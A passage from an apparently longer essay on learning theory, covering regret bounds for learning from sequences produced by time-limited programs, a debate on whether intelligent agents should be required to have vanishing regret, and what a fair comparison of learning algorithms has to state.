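Most finite-sample guarantees assume that examples are independent draws from one source. Without this assumption, even a very simple rule may be impossible to learn. Suppose a learner must label numbers between 0 and 1 as above or below an unknown cut-off. An adversary starts by asking about 0.5 and calls every answer wrong. If the learner says "above", the cut-off must be higher than 0.5, so the adversary asks about 0.75 next, and so on. The learner is wrong every time, yet some cut-off always fits all the labels.

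Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, replace the adversary with a world that has limited computing power. An unknown program generates a sequence of T cases within a known time limit, and the cases may depend on one another in any way. A fixed rule from a class F labels them, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The paper proves that a single algorithm has vanishing average regret against every such program. Up to a constant factor, its total regret is at most

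d log T + d · K² · 2^K,

where d is the VC dimension of F, which measures how complex the class is, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the cases in time.

The algorithm uses a simulator that gives every possible sequence at least about 1/(K² · 2^K) times the probability the true program gives it. It draws sample cases from the simulator and lists the ways rules in F could label them. It then trains a predictor for each list of labels. When the real cases arrive, it chooses among these predictors at random, giving more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes.

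The second term of the bound does not grow with T, but it is about 100,000d if K is 10 bits and about 10³⁴d if K is 100 bits. The bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds this term, so the algorithm could take as long to predict well as the learner that guesses for its first 10³⁰ examples. Here too, a learner can save data by using more computation. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm whose regret is only about d log T + dK, but its running time grows exponentially with T.

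The algorithm also needs an oracle that finds a rule in F to fit any set of labelled examples, if one exists. The running time excludes this search, which is the entire difficulty of learning parity from 100 examples. Even with the oracle, the bound on running time grows with T^d. For parities of ten bits out of 1,000, d is between 60 and 77, so the bound is useless in practice.

The result also requires that the true rule belongs to F and does not change in response to the learner's predictions. Voitovych and colleagues prove that if the true rule can lie outside F, no learner that draws a finite number of sequences from the simulator can guarantee vanishing average regret, even for cut-offs. With an accurate simulator that can also continue any given sequence, total regret grows only as √(dT), so average regret vanishes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient simulator can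 continue sequences for all time-limited programs at once, but efficient simulators exist for some narrower families, such as systems whose next state is a linear function of the present one plus random noise.

Since the learner's predictions never affect which cases come next, the theorem does not cover the two buttons.

### Whether to demand vanishing regret

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues that a definition of intelligence should require low regret across a broad class of environments. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average under its own prior, but if that prior is dogmatic, the agent may do very badly in the actual world. Kosoy doubts that intelligent agents do well in our world by coincidence. It is also easier to explain how evolution produced general intelligence in a limited range of surroundings if intelligence works in most environments.

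Kosoy accepts that no agent can have low regret in every environment, because of traps like the two buttons, so the class must leave some environments out. One suggestion is to assume a world where agents can learn enough about each danger before they meet it.

Critics reply that we have no good reason to rule out either version of the two buttons, and that an agent facing them should maximise its expected reward. Evolution may also have given animals a good prior for this world. If so, a Bayesian agent's success would not be a coincidence either.

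A more practical objection is that agents with low regret have to explore. Suppose an agent that uses Thompson sampling assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that starting a nuclear war would be beneficial. It acts on that hypothesis in about 5% of its draws, so if the probability stays the same, it has a 64% chance of starting a war within 20 draws. Kosoy answers that such an agent would probably reject the hypothesis before acting on it, but has not proved this.

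Kosoy also concedes that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how one describes it. If a fair coin inside the world decides which button is good, there is only one environment, and every policy in it has an expected reward of ½ per step and zero regret. The agent is in the same position as before, but the trap is gone because the uncertainty about which button is good now counts as chance in the environment instead of the agent's ignorance.

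Low regret within a class also guarantees nothing outside it. Suppose an agent loses 1 point whenever it takes a bad action and nothing when it takes a good one. It sees a series of zeros and ones that its actions don't affect, and its class contains only environments where each digit is an independent draw with the same odds. One policy takes the bad action for as long as the digits alternate perfectly, and the good action ever after. In any environment in the class, it loses at most 3 points on average, so its average regret per step approaches zero. But in a world outside the class where the digits always alternate, it takes the bad action forever. A Bayes-optimal policy for the same class would never take the bad action, because the good one is better whatever the digits are.

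Vanishing regret is a reasonable demand when the agent can recover from its mistakes, since it protects against a bad prior. It is a poor guide to irreversible choices, where the agent has to rely on what it already believes.

### What a fair comparison has to state

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until it specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of performance and the resources. The resources include computation, memory, examples, time and outside tools. A claim that one learning algorithm is better than another needs the same details.

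The distribution of tasks matters because, as Majumdar proves, an arbitrarily small change in it can make a system fail a definition that it previously met. If the definition has a sharp threshold, this failure may not reflect a large drop in performance. For example, a system that must succeed on 99% of tasks, and only just does so, will fail if the share of tasks it can't do rises from 1% to 1.1%, although its average performance hardly changes. Reporting the average as well as whether the system meets the definition would make this clear.

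To compare algorithms fairly, we must also state what information each one had in advance. In the parity example, a program with the ten positions built in has about 78 bits of information that its rivals lack. If those positions were a guess, a test with ten new positions will reveal this. New questions can likewise reveal that a language model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, provided that they are of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. Prior information also includes the class of rules and any settings that the developers tuned beforehand. If they spent years tuning one algorithm and an afternoon tuning the other, the results partly reflect that difference in effort.

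One wrong label in a hundred was enough to remove the advantage of Gaussian elimination, so a comparison of learning algorithms should include how reliable the labels are and whether the examples are independent, as well as the number of examples.

Computation for training and computation for use should be counted separately. Sunehag distinguishes the work of acquiring an ability from the work of exercising it. A table of solved chess endgames, for example, takes a great deal of computation to build and very little to consult. If building the table takes as much computation as searching 10,000 positions from scratch, it saves computation overall for someone who will look up a million positions, but not for someone who will look up 100.

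The computation needed to use a model also depends on how reliable the answer has to be. In one of Sunehag's examples, one model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 40%. For at least a 90% chance of success, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. If each attempt takes one unit of computation for the first model and four for the second, the second uses slightly less in total, at 20 units against 22. But for at least a 50% chance, the first needs 7 attempts and the second needs 2, so the first uses less, at 7 units against 8.
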